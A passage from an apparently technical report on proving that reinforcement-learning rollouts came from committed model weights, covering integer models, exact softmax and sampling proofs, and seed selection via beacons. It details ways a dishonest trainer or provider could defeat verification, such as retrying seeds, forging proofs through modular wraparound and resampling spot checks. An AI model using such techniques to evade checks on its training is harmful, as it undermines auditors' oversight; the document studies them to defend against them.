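2. The prover subtracts a number from each row of scores, chosen so that the exponentials of the shifted scores add up to 1. This makes division unnecessary.
3. The prover splits each shifted score into digits and looks up an exponential for each digit. For example, exp(−5,347/s) equals exp(−5,300/s) × exp(−47/s), where s is a fixed scale. Two tables with 100 rows each can therefore replace one with 10,000.
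4. The proof does not cover how the prover found the number subtracted in step 2. It only shows that the resulting weights in each row add up to 1, within a tolerance for rounding errors.
5. Another sumcheck proves the multiplication by the value vectors.

The tolerance is a weakness if the goal is to prove exactly which tokens a model sampled. If two slightly different shifts both pass the test in step 4, the verifier accepts either result. A trainer could then try several variants until one tips a close token choice the way the trainer wants. This matters little for Sun and colleagues' purpose, which was to show a regulator that an answer came from a particular model. Solberg points out more generally that zkLLM and zkGPT approximate nonlinear functions without fixing the exact integer results of the model being served.

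#### Sable's approach

Sable defines every step so that only one result is valid. For softmax, it first finds the highest score in the row and subtracts each score from it. For example, the scores 7, 5 and 4 give differences of 0, 2 and 3. The small exponential table from the introduction, with rows (0, 10), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 0), maps these differences to 10, 1 and 0, which sum to 11. The weights are therefore 10/11, 1/11 and 0.

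The prover also has to show that 7 is the highest score. It names the position where this score occurs, and the proof recomputes the score from that position's key. If the prover claimed a maximum of 8, no position would match. If it claimed 5, the score of 7 would give a difference of −2, which has no row in the table.

For each score, the prover does one lookup in the exponential table and commits to the resulting number. Sable divides the matrix of scores into tiles of 128 × 128 and omits those in which every score would relate a token to a later one. Even so, the scores account for about a fifth of all lookups at 4,096 tokens and nearly half at 16,384. Long rollouts therefore take more work per token to prove than short ones.

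### Working with small numbers

Proof systems usually compute with remainders modulo a prime number p. In zkLLM, p has about 255 bits, so intermediate values stay far below it. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits into 31 bits. This makes the arithmetic much faster, but intermediate values can exceed p and wrap around, so p + 5 and 5 are identical in the proof. A prover could exploit this to get a false computation accepted.

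Solberg gives an example from normalization. To look up an inverse square root, the prover has to scale the sum of a vector's squares by a power of four so that it falls between 16,384 and 65,535. If the sum is 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets 32,512 with a remainder of 2. A cheating prover could multiply by 16,384 instead. The product is p + 32,767, which the proof system treats as 32,767 because it works modulo p, and that number is also in the permitted range. The next step of the model would then use a scale that is wrong by a factor of 256. Sable prevents this with an additional lookup that permits scaling up only if the sum is below 65,536. In a test, the verifier rejected the forged proof, but accepted it once Solberg had removed the extra check from both prover and verifier.

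Every other operation needs a similar bound. Each sum in the model's linear layers has at most 32,768 products of numbers between −127 and 127, so it stays below 2²⁹. The sums over value vectors in attention could grow larger, so Sable computes them in blocks of 4,096 positions and rounds each block's sum before combining the results.

The number of lookups can also wrap around. If a prover used a false entry a exactly p times, its fractions in the LogUp check would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the check would not detect the false entry. A proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore divides them into 726 groups of at most 2³⁰ lookups and counts the entries in each group separately.

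### Fitting the proof into memory

The intermediate values for 16,384 tokens take up several terabytes, but the GPU Solberg used has 96 GB of memory. The prover therefore handles one layer at a time. It first runs the model forward, committing to each layer's intermediate values and then deleting them. It keeps only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next.

After the forward run, the prover hashes all the commitments to obtain the random numbers for the checks. If it knew these numbers earlier, it could choose false values that pass. The prover then goes through the layers in reverse order, from the logits back to the input, and recomputes each layer's values from the vectors it kept. It has to recompute them once more at the end to answer the verifier's random spot checks on the committed data.

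This keeps peak GPU memory use at 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384, so the rollout of 8,499 tokens should fit. But the GPU ran out of memory when Solberg tried a sequence of about 32,000 tokens, so Sable in its current form could not prove the longest rollouts that Mellum 2's 40,960-token cap allows. Gailly and colleagues distribute a proof across several machines, which could help by reducing the memory that each one needs. Solberg also notes that some recent models restrict attention in most layers to a window of nearby positions, which would remove most of the attention scores from the proof.

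### Why an integer model has to generate the rollouts

All of these methods prove statements about integers, but language models normally run on floating-point numbers, where the order of additions can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 after each addition, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010 because 1,008 rounds up.

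Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the program and on how many texts they are processing at once. The same weights, text and seed can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on which other rollouts are in the batch. An exact proof requires each input to have exactly one result, which ordinary floating-point generation does not guarantee. A developer could fix the order of every sum and prove the rounding at each step, but current software does not fix that order.

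A conversion program produces Sable's integer model by turning the trained weights into integers between −127 and 127, with shared scaling factors that are powers of two. It also multiplies the vectors between layers by a fixed random rotation, which reduces rounding error by spreading unusually large values over many entries. The model's integer additions are exact, so their order no longer affects the result. Solberg's software for running the model can generate many texts at once and computes each one exactly as it would if generating it alone. It uses the GPU's floating-point units for part of the attention calculation, because these give exact integer results as long as the sums stay below 2²⁴.

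The trainer must also generate the rollouts with this integer model, because proving rollouts from the usual 16-bit model with the integer model would almost always fail. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Agreement may well be higher on a model's own answers, since much of that text is predictable. But even if the two versions agreed on 99.9% of tokens and their disagreements were independent, only about one in 3,000 rollouts of 8,000 tokens would match completely.

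The integer model must also have a result for the text, which it does only if every intermediate value stays within its allowed range. Solberg ran about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately unusual sequences through the converted models and found no value outside its range. The test did not cover text that the models generated themselves. The ranges were also calibrated on one fixed set of weights, so a trainer would have to make sure that they still fit as the weights change.

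### What the integer model costs in accuracy

Solberg compared the integer models with their 16-bit originals and with versions in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that many providers use to save memory and time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Version | Perplexity vs. 16-bit | Same top token as 16-bit | MMLU | GSM8K |
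|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

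The integer versions are clearly worse than FP8, but they are still capable models. The 16-bit and integer versions of Qwen2.5-32B disagree on the top token at 13.7% of positions, but the integer version's accuracy in predicting the actual next token of WikiText-2 is only 1.6 percentage points lower (60.4% versus 62.0%).

Average scores can hide changes in behavior, though. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a conversational step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. The conversational answers were correct less often than the direct ones, and Solberg attributes most of the lost accuracy to this switch. In reinforcement learning, such a change would affect which kinds of answers the update can reinforce.

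Some of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Solberg closed about 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B by giving its queries and keys 12 bits instead of 8. But the scores then no longer fit into the exponential table, so each would need an extra rounding step, which would make the proof an estimated 30% to 68% slower, depending on the length of the text. Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys closed 23% and 53% of the gap for the two Qwen3 models, without adding computation to the proof. The results table already includes this improvement.

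Most of the remaining loss in Sable probably comes from rounding vectors to 8 bits before each matrix multiplication. On Qwen3-32B, skipping the rounding before the MLP's last multiplication removed 57% of the gap. The lookup tables seem to matter less. Replacing the softmax step with precise floating-point arithmetic did not improve Qwen2.5-32B at all. In Wang's results, using tables of 65,536 entries for softmax, activation functions and normalization changed the perplexity of three smaller models by less than 0.0001.

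Solberg tested finished models, not training runs, so it is still unclear how well reinforcement learning would work with rollouts from such a model. If the update still ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the difference between the two versions would add to the existing mismatch between generation and training software.

### Generation speed

A training step can require millions of tokens, so an integer model that generated text very slowly would be impractical even if proofs took no compute. Solberg compared the speed of integer and FP8 versions of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 512. When generating one text at a time, the integer version was slightly faster, at 27.5 tokens per second compared with 25.3 for FP8. In batches of 32, it generated 428.5 tokens per second, which was 79% of the FP8 version's 542.0.

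The integer model was even slower at reading prompts, taking 2.7 times as long as the FP8 model in batches of 32, so its throughput over the whole task was only 58% of FP8's. Math training usually has short prompts and long answers, so the 79% figure is probably more representative there, although the integer model's slower attention would matter more in rollouts of 8,000 tokens. Part of the gap comes from the implementation. For example, Solberg's software reads only two prompts at a time and uses matrix multiplication code designed for an older generation of GPUs.

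Mixture-of-experts models are currently much slower. In batches of 32, the integer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B generated 131 tokens per second, compared with 412 for Qwen3-32B, although it should be fast because it uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. The software computes the experts with code written for the prover, and that code is inefficient when a model generates one token at a time.

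## Choosing random numbers that the trainer cannot steer

A valid proof shows that a rollout follows from the committed weights and a particular seed. This guarantee is weak if the trainer picks the seed. Suppose the policy hard-codes the expected answer in 1% of its rollouts. A trainer who tries 500 seeds will find at least one such rollout with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. They can then record that seed and prove only that rollout. They can also stop any other rollout as soon as it departs from the behavior they want.

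The damage depends on how many seeds the trainer can choose separately. If each of 1,024 rollouts has its own seed, the trainer can fill the whole batch with hard-coded answers by trying about 100 seeds per rollout. If one seed s_k determines all the random numbers of step k, as in the training relation above, the trainer can only accept or reject entire batches. An honest batch contains about ten hard-coded answers, and the batch with the most out of 500 typically contains about 21. This steering is much weaker, but doubling the frequency of a rare behavior at every step could still change what the model learns.

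### How Sable derives its random numbers

For an ordinary reply, Sable avoids the problem by letting the client supply the random number n, called a nonce because it is meant to be used once. As in the relation above, both sides hash n together with the weight commitment C, the prompt x and the decoding rule D to get the seed r. For token number t, they hash r together with t and keep the last 30 bits, which give a whole number u_t between 0 and 1,073,741,823. Dividing u_t by 2³⁰ gives a draw between 0 and 1, so 773,094,113 corresponds to the draw of 0.72 in the earlier example.

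The verifier computes all the u_t itself and checks the proof against them, so the proof doesn't have to cover the hashes.

Any change to a hash's input gives an unrelated output, so someone who controls one input can produce as many seeds as they like. Sable's server controls none of the inputs, because the client chooses n and x and checks D, and C comes from the public registry. The server can still reject an unfavorable seed by refusing to answer, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt.

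Fixing the seed also helps verifiers who don't use cryptographic proofs. *DiFR* describes a method that compares a provider's tokens with those a trusted reference implementation generates from the same seed, which leaves the provider few valid outputs.

### Replacing the client

A network that buys rollouts from strangers' machines can act as the client and send each machine a nonce. A developer who trains on its own machines has no client, and it controls the weights, the prompts and the decoding rule. It therefore needs a random value R_k from outside for every step k. Before it learns R_k, it publishes M_k, a hash of the weight commitment together with the prompt list and the rules that it has to fix in advance. The seed is then

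s_k = Hash(k, M_k, R_k).

Committees and auditors already use this pattern. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites RFC 3797, an internet standards document on selecting committee members at random. Under that procedure, the organizers publish the list of candidates before the random inputs exist. The paper also describes an audit procedure in which the auditor publishes a statement and later hashes it with a public random value.

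#### A nonce from the auditor

The simplest source is an auditor who waits for M_k and then sends a fresh random number, R_k. The trainer cannot predict it and, if the auditor sends only one, cannot choose it. But everyone else has to trust the auditor. An auditor colluding with the trainer could send the number early, or send several and let the trainer pick, and the final record would look the same. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a third party who checks the result later needs authenticated evidence of the exchange. The auditor could provide some by signing M_k, R_k and the time together, although a signature does not rule out collusion.

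If the weights are public, the auditor could also steer the training by trying many nonces and sending the one whose rollouts have the effect they prefer. To prevent this, the trainer can choose a secret random number, put a commitment to it in M_k, and include the number itself in the hash input for the seed. The auditor then cannot calculate the seed before sending the nonce.

#### A public randomness beacon

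A beacon is a service that publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) operates one that releases 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). The rule for step k might be to use the first release at least ten seconds after an independent service has timestamped M_k. Anyone could then look up the value and recompute the seed. The rule has to name the release in advance, because a trainer who could choose among past releases would again have many seeds to try. The timestamp is also needed because the beacon's clock does not show when the trainer committed.

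Outsiders have to trust a beacon's operator. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) lists two things users expect: nobody outside the beacon can predict a value before its release, and the operator did not draw it long in advance. If an operator leaked future values to the trainer, the trainer could adjust M_k until the seed was favorable, and the published record would not reveal it.

Combining several beacons reduces this risk. If the users XOR the beacons' values (compare them bit by bit and write 1 where they differ), the result is random as long as one of the values is. This works only if the values are chosen independently. Otherwise, a dishonest operator whose beacon publishes last can read the other values and choose its own to produce any result.

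Blockchains are another public source, since each new block has a hash that is hard to predict. But whoever produces a block may be able to discard it if they dislike its hash. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that block hashes may be biased and combines them with measurements from a quantum computer. The latest block hash determines which random circuits the computer must run, and its operator must post the measured results before a deadline that is too short for an ordinary computer to simulate the circuits. A statistical test then shows that the results contain fresh randomness, even if the operator is dishonest. If the verifier may be dishonest too, the hash of the block that contains the results also goes into the final random number. The method runs on existing quantum computers, but checking the results takes a lot of computation.

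#### A key committed before the run

If the trainer commits to a secret key K before the first step, it needs no outside source of randomness during training. It computes each seed from K, k and M_k with a pseudorandom function. *FlashProve-Next* uses such a key for ordinary replies. The provider commits to the key as part of the model's public identifier, so it cannot switch keys between replies.

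A secret key helps keep closed models private. When the random numbers are public, every published token reveals something about the logits. For example, if a draw of 0.72 produced "equal", the running total of the probabilities was at most 0.72 before adding "equal" and more than 0.72 after. Over millions of tokens, this adds up to a lot of information about the model. Keeping K secret prevents this leak, but the verifier can no longer compute the random numbers, so the proof must cover that computation too.

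Committing to a key does not stop the trainer from steering the random numbers, because the trainer knows K and can calculate every seed in advance. Yeoh and colleagues describe this weakness in verifiable random functions, which let the owner of a secret key prove that an output belongs to a given input. The key and the input together determine the output, so someone who knows the key and can influence the input can try many inputs in private and submit the one whose output they prefer. In training, the trainer controls the weights and the prompts, which are part of the input.

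If M_k were removed from the formula, the seed would stay the same, but the trainer would still know it while preparing the step and could reorder the prompts until the random numbers produced convenient answers. A closed model therefore needs both a secret key K and an outside value R_k. If the trainer commits to K before the run and receives R_k only after publishing M_k, a seed computed from K, k, M_k and R_k is hidden from the public, and the trainer cannot predict it before publishing M_k.

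### Weights first, randomness second, rollouts third

If the trainer learns R_k before committing to the weights, it can steer the seed by making tiny changes to them. Changing any one of Qwen2.5-32B's roughly 33 billion weights by the smallest possible amount gives a new commitment and a completely different seed, but the model behaves almost exactly as before. With 500 slightly different versions of the weights, the trainer has 500 seeds to choose from.

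An exact proof of the weight update would accept only one version of the updated weights, but a proof that tolerates rounding differences would accept many. Keeping the weights secret can give the trainer another way to change the seed. A commitment that hides the weights has to include a random value, called a salt, because outsiders could otherwise test guesses about the weights against the commitment. A trainer who can choose a new salt gets a new commitment, and therefore a new seed, without changing the weights.

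Lim and Yong measured how fast such a search can be in a related setting. In their system, a provider commits to the intermediate results of a model run and then proves only a random sample of its parts. The random numbers used to choose the sample don't affect the tokens. If the sample depends only on the commitment, a provider who has falsified something can make a small change, commit again and repeat until the sample misses the false parts. In a test on GPT-2 with two false parts among 25, a random sample of ten missed both 33.9% of the time. With retries, the cheating provider succeeded in all 200 trials, after three attempts on average and 16 at most. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

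*FlashProve-Next* also checks random samples, and compensates for retries by checking more samples. If a provider falsifies half the work in one part of the computation, its chance of passing a single attempt with 105 samples from that part is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service, the probability of passing at least once is only about 2⁻⁴¹.

The only remedy for retries of the sampling seed is to prevent them, because checking more samples cannot compensate for them. Every retried rollout is a genuine output of the model and would pass any number of checks, so each new seed still has a 1% chance of giving the trainer the hard-coded answer.

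Generating the rollouts before R_k arrives does not help a cheater, because the recorded tokens would almost certainly not match the random numbers and the proof would fail. For the same reason, an honest trainer cannot save time by starting early.

### One commitment per step

Even if the trainer has to commit before the beacon publishes its random value, it could register 500 parallel commitments for the same step, wait for the beacon and continue with the one that gives the best rollouts. Lim and Yong therefore call for a service that records exactly one commitment per task before the random value exists and ties every retry to the original task. Their software does not include this service, so anyone who deploys the software has to build the service themselves. Yeoh and colleagues prevent a similar choice among parallel runs by having the verifier set a start time and use the first result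 posted after it.

If a machine crashes, the trainer can resume with the same M_k and R_k, which reproduces the same rollouts. But developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when a run goes badly and continue with a different setting, such as a lower learning rate. The new branch has new weights and new random numbers, which gives the trainer another chance at an outcome it wants. If that outcome has a 1% chance in each branch, ten such restarts raise the chance of getting it at least once to about 10%. The record therefore has to include abandoned branches, so that an auditor can count them and ask for reasons.

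*FlashProve-Next* allows this kind of freedom. Its random numbers depend on the committed key, a nonce from the client and a nonce that the server draws for each attempt, so a provider can try many server nonces in private. The paper explicitly does not try to prevent this or other small manipulations that save the provider no compute. This makes sense for a system meant to catch providers who secretly run cheaper models. But a dishonest trainer wants to influence the text, so a training system would have to remove the server's nonce or make the trainer commit to it before R_k is known.

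Tolerating rounding differences gives the provider some choice even with a fixed seed, because more than one token can be valid when a draw falls close to a boundary. If this happened at only 0.25% of positions, the provider would have about ten choices in a 4,000-token rollout, enough to produce roughly a thousand different texts. Sable uses an exact integer model, so the provider has no such choice.

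In an optional mode of *FlashProve-Next*, the server sends a hash of its record when the reply ends, and the client or an auditor stores this hash before releasing a random seed. This order is closer to what training needs, but the server has already chosen the tokens by the time the seed is released, and the seed only selects which parts of the computation to check.

### What the wait costs

If the auditor is always online, the trainer waits about one network round trip for R_k. At 0.1 seconds per step, this adds less than two minutes to a run of 1,000 steps. The average wait for the next release from NIST's beacon is 30 seconds, which adds more than eight hours over 1,000 steps. That is 25% more training time if a step otherwise takes two minutes, and 5% more if it takes ten. A safety margin after the timestamp makes the wait longer.

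The trainer can use part of the wait for work that does not depend on the random numbers, such as running the model over the prompts and storing the keys and values. Its machines could also work on proofs for earlier steps. In asynchronous training, they can continue unfinished rollouts under the previous weights, although those rollouts will be older when the update uses them.

Using one beacon value for ten steps would cut the average wait to three seconds per step. But the trainer would know the value before committing to the weights of the later steps, which is safe only if they have no choices left. They would have to commit to the prompt lists and all settings in advance, derive the salts from a committed key, and prove each weight update exactly. Under these conditions, a single random value could even determine every rollout of the run, provided it is revealed after the trainer commits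 to the starting weights and the full training specification. Asynchronous training does not meet these conditions if machine timing decides which rollouts enter an update.

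## Proving that temperature and top-p picked the recorded token

The forward pass gives the prover a logit for every vocabulary token at every generated position, and the seed gives it one random number per position. The decoding rule, Pick_D in the training relation, turns these into a token, and the proof must show that this token is the recorded one.

### The sampling rule in integers

The introduction described sampling with decimal probabilities, whose last digits depend on the software that computes them. Solberg therefore defines Sable's sampling rule entirely on integers. Logits are whole numbers in units of 1/256, so 768 stands for a logit of 3. For a temperature T and a 30-bit random number u, the rule has four steps:

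1. Subtract each token's logit z_j from the largest logit, z_max, and give the token the weight p_j = round(4,096 · exp(−(z_max − z_j)/(256 · T))).
2. Add up all the weights to get Z.
3. Scale the random number to this total: w = u · Z / 2³⁰, rounded down.
4. Go through the vocabulary in its fixed order, adding up the weights, and pick the first token at which the running total exceeds w.

The most likely token always has the weight 4,096. Scaling the random number up to Z avoids dividing every weight by Z. Each token gets a non-overlapping interval of p_j possible values of w, so exactly one token matches the value drawn. Because u can take about a billion values, each token's probability of selection differs from p_j/Z by less than one in a billion.

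The table continues the earlier example, "6 × 7 is", at temperature 1 with a fifth token added.

| Token | Logit | Weight | Values of w that select it | With top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 | 0 to 4,095 |
| equal | 2 | 1,507 | 4,096 to 5,602 | 4,096 to 5,602 |
| the | 1 | 554 | 5,603 to 6,156 | 5,603 to 6,156 |
| 48 | 0 | 204 | 6,157 to 6,360 | removed |
| about | −1 | 75 | 6,361 to 6,435 | removed |

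The weights add up to Z = 6,436. If the random number is 0.97 (u = 1,041,529,569), then w = 6,242, and the rule picks the fourth token, "48". With top-p at 0.9, the kept tokens must total at least 90% of 6,436, or 5,792.4. The top two total only 5,603, so the third is also kept, which brings the total to 6,157. The same random number now gives w = 5,972, which selects the third token, "the".

### What the prover commits and what the verifier checks

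For each generated token, Sable's prover commits to the weights of all 152,064 vocabulary entries. It proves each weight correct by looking it up in a table that lists the weight for every possible gap between a logit and the largest one. The temperature is built into this table, so the proof needs no extra arithmetic to apply it. A training run that changes the temperature partway through needs a table for each value, and the verifier must know in advance which table applies.

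The prover also has to identify the largest logit, which it does as for the largest attention score, by naming its position.

The record shows which token the trainer claims, so the verifier knows which vocabulary entries come before it. A single sumcheck over the vocabulary then proves three sums: the total weight Z, the weight A of all entries before the recorded token, and the weight P of the token itself. For the token "48", Z is 6,436, A is 6,157 and P is 204.

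To compute w, the prover next multiplies u by Z. The product can have up to 60 bits, but Sable computes with a 31-bit prime, so the prover writes both numbers in base 1,024 and proves the multiplication digit by digit, with carries, as in long multiplication. In the example, u has the digits 993, 286 and 737, and Z has the digits 0, 6 and 292. The product has six digits. Dropping the last three divides it by 2³⁰ and leaves 0, 6 and 98, so w = 6 × 1,024 + 98 = 6,242.

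Finally, the proof has to show that A ≤ w < A + P. The prover does this by showing that two differences are not negative:

- w − A = 6,242 − 6,157 = 85
- A + P − 1 − w = 6,157 + 204 − 1 − 6,242 = 118

Suppose the trainer records "the" instead. Then A is 5,603 and P is 554, and the second difference is −86. Modulo the prime, −86 becomes a number just below 2³¹, which is outside the permitted 30-bit range, so the check fails.

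All this takes 21 committed numbers and 18 range lookups per generated token, plus one committed weight and one table lookup per vocabulary entry.

### Why top-p is harder

With plain sampling, each token's weight depends only on its own logit and the largest one, but with top-p, whether a token can be drawn also depends on every token more likely than it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the cutoff depends on the order of 152,064 weights and differs at every position.

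Top-p depends only on where the sorted list of weights is cut, not on the order of the tokens on either side, so a prover doesn't have to prove the full order. Sampling software can find the cutoff by sorting the weights, and a prover could do the same by committing to a sorted copy, proving that it contains the same entries as the original, and comparing each entry with its neighbor.

### Proving top-p with a threshold

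Sable's decoding rule has no top-p setting, but Solberg's method for selecting experts in mixture-of-experts models can be adapted to provide one. The prover names a threshold θ, the weight of the least likely token that stays in. It marks each vocabulary entry as above, equal to or below θ, and proves two sums: H, the total weight of the entries above θ, and K, the total weight of those above or equal to it. The verifier checks that

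H < p · Z ≤ K.

The right-hand inequality shows that the kept tokens reach the required share, and the left-hand one shows that they would not reach it without the tokens at the threshold. In the example, θ is 554, and 5,603 < 5,792.4 ≤ 6,157. If the prover claimed θ = 204 to keep "48", H would be 6,157, which is too large. If it claimed θ = 1,507 to remove "the", K would be 5,603, which is too small. A value that no token has, such as 400, also fails because H and K are then equal.

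The proof must also show that the marks are correct. Each entry has two yes-or-no flags, one for whether its weight is above θ and one for whether it equals θ, and a range lookup checks the flags against the weight. For example, marking "48", whose weight is 204, as above θ = 554 would require 204 − 554 − 1 = −351 to be nonnegative. The draw then works as before, with K in place of Z and only the kept weights in the sums. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, is simpler because the proof only has to count the kept entries, as it does for experts.

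The decoding rule must specify in advance how to handle ties, because the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 4,096 and many of the 152,064 tokens must have the same weight. Suppose "48" also had the weight 554. Then Z would be 6,786 and the target 6,107.4. "42", "equal" and one of the two tied tokens would reach the target with a total weight of 6,157, but the threshold does not determine which tied token to keep. *FlashProve-Next*, which also finds the cutoff without sorting, keeps all tokens tied at the threshold, while Sable's expert selection keeps the ones that come first in a fixed order. The decoding rule can use either method.

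*FlashProve-Next* accepts ordinary floating-point models, whose logits are known only to within a rounding error. This makes the exact cutoff uncertain, so the proof identifies which tokens are certainly in the kept set and which might be. The paper compared this with a simpler method that loosens the threshold itself, using 4,096 tokens, a top-p of 0.95 and logit errors of up to 0.1. The simpler method would have accepted an average of 676 different tokens per step, compared with 2.6 for the paper's method, so a verifier using it would learn very little about whether the trainer followed the random number.

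### Gumbel-max sampling

Much of the software that generates rollouts does not draw tokens from running totals. According to *DiFR*, most modern systems, including the widely used vLLM, use the Gumbel-max method because it is faster on graphics processors. It draws a separate random number r_j between 0 and 1 for every vocabulary entry, converts it into noise g_j = −ln(−ln r_j), and picks the token with the largest value of

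z_j + T · g_j,

where z_j is now the logit in ordinary units. The resulting probabilities are exactly those of ordinary temperature sampling. If the five random numbers in the example are 0.30, 0.86, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.10, then "42" scores 2.81 and "equal" scores 3.89, which is the highest score, so the method picks "equal".

This rule looks attractive for a proof because it only requires checking that no other token has a higher score, without computing exponentials of the logits, a total or a long multiplication. It doesn't make top-p easier, though, because the software still has to remove the excluded tokens first.

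Gumbel-max is also less sensitive to rounding errors than a single draw from running totals, where a small change in one early weight shifts the boundaries of every later token. With Gumbel-max, a small change can alter the choice only if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. *FlashProve-Next* measured how often two slightly different sets of logits select the same token with the same random numbers. On artificial logits for 4,096 tokens with noise of scale 0.1, the choices matched at 95% of positions with Gumbel-max and at 55% with a single draw. In *DiFR*'s tests on real models, over 98% of tokens matched when the verifier repeated the sampling with the same seed.

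An exact integer model has no rounding differences, so it gains little from this advantage. It would still help if a small draft model proposed tokens to speed up generation, since the proposals would match the main model's choices more often. But Gumbel-max requires much more hashing, because it needs 152,064 random numbers per token instead of one. The hash function BLAKE3 yields sixteen 32-bit numbers each time its core function runs, so a rollout of 8,000 tokens would require about 76 million runs. Sable's verifier needs 4.2 million runs to check an entire proof of 4,096 tokens.

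If the random numbers come from a secret key, the prover must also prove these hashes. Solberg measured 1.3 microseconds per run in large blocks, which suggests that proving the noise alone would take roughly 100 seconds per rollout. With a single draw per token, the same rollout needs only 8,000 random numbers.

#### Drawing a bucket first

*FlashProve-Next* uses a secret key and must tolerate rounding errors, so it combines the two methods. It divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 neighboring tokens and adds up the kept weights in each. It then picks a bucket by Gumbel-max, with one noise value per bucket, and uses running totals to draw a token from that bucket.

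Choosing a bucket first and then a token within it does not change the probabilities. Suppose the buckets in the example held two tokens each, so that "42" and "equal" shared one with a total weight of 5,603. The sampler would choose that bucket with probability 5,603/6,157 and then "42" with probability 4,096/5,603. Multiplying the two gives 4,096/6,157, the same probability as drawing "42" directly.

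A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has 4,748 buckets. One call to the keyed random function supplies noise for 16 buckets, so checking a token takes 297 calls, plus one for the draw inside the bucket. Separate noise for every token would require more than 50 times as much hashing in the proof. The whole sampling check needs an estimated 13 to 24 committed values per vocabulary entry, while an earlier design with separate noise and sorting needed about 218.

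Buckets also limit how far a rounding error can spread. In the test with noisy logits, the choices matched at 87% of positions, a rate much closer to that of Gumbel-max than to that of the single draw. *FlashProve-Next* rejects a single draw over the whole vocabulary because a tolerance for rounding would then make even very unlikely tokens acceptable whenever the random number fell near them. The bucketed rule slowed generation with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by 3.8% to 7.2%.

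### What the sampling check costs

Solberg compared proofs of 4,096-token sequences with and without random sampling. At temperature 1.0, the proof had 304 more lookups and was 0.08 MiB larger than with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. It took 92.3 seconds, compared with 92.5 for greedy decoding, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

These numbers understate the work of proving token choices, for two reasons. First, greedy decoding already requires one lookup per vocabulary entry to show that no other token has a higher logit. Sampling replaces those lookups with the ones for the weights, so the weight lookups do not appear in the difference. The 304 additional lookups are 19 per generated token, of which 18 are the range checks and one is most likely for the position of the largest logit. Second, each test sequence contained only 16 generated tokens.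 A training rollout can easily have 8,000, or 500 times as many.

Solberg's runtime model can estimate the proving time at that length. Converted to the GPU in the tests, it predicts about 0.20 nanoseconds per committed number and 0.15 per lookup. The real prover was 1.6 to 2.5 times slower than the model predicted, so the table doubles these figures to estimate the time for a rollout with a 500-token prompt and 8,000 generated tokens on Qwen2.5-32B.

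| Step | Committed numbers per vocabulary entry | Lookups per vocabulary entry | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the logits | 1 | 3 | 1.6 s |
| Plain temperature sampling | 1 | 1 | 0.9 s |
| Top-p with a threshold, in addition | 2 | 1 | 1.4 s |

Proving the forward pass for this rollout would take just under 200 seconds, based on Solberg's measurements for 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Proving plain sampling would add about 0.5% to that time, and proving all three steps would add about 2%, roughly as much as adding one layer to a 64-layer model. The committed weights would add about 0.35 MB to a proof of well over 100 MB. All these figures are estimates, and the one for top-p is the least certain because Sable does not include it.

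The share would be larger for small models because their vocabularies are not proportionally smaller. Qwen3-4B has almost the same vocabulary as Qwen2.5-32B, but it has only 36 layers, and they are narrower, so its MLPs process about a fifth as many values per token. Sampling with top-p might then add around 10%. Nearly all of the work would still go into proving that the logits are right.

### Tokens that can never be drawn

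Rounding the weights to integers prevents Sable from ever drawing very unlikely tokens. If a token's probability is less than 1/8,192 (2⁻¹³) of the most likely token's, its weight is below one half and rounds to zero. At temperature 1, this affects every token whose logit is more than about 9 below the highest. If the top token has a probability of 50%, the cutoff is about 0.006%. Tokens just above the cutoff round up to a weight of 1, which nearly doubles their chance of being drawn.

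Each excluded token is very unlikely, but there can be more than 100,000 of them. If together they had 0.1% of the probability at each position, ordinary sampling would pick about eight of them in a rollout of 8,000 tokens. This could matter because reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy samples.

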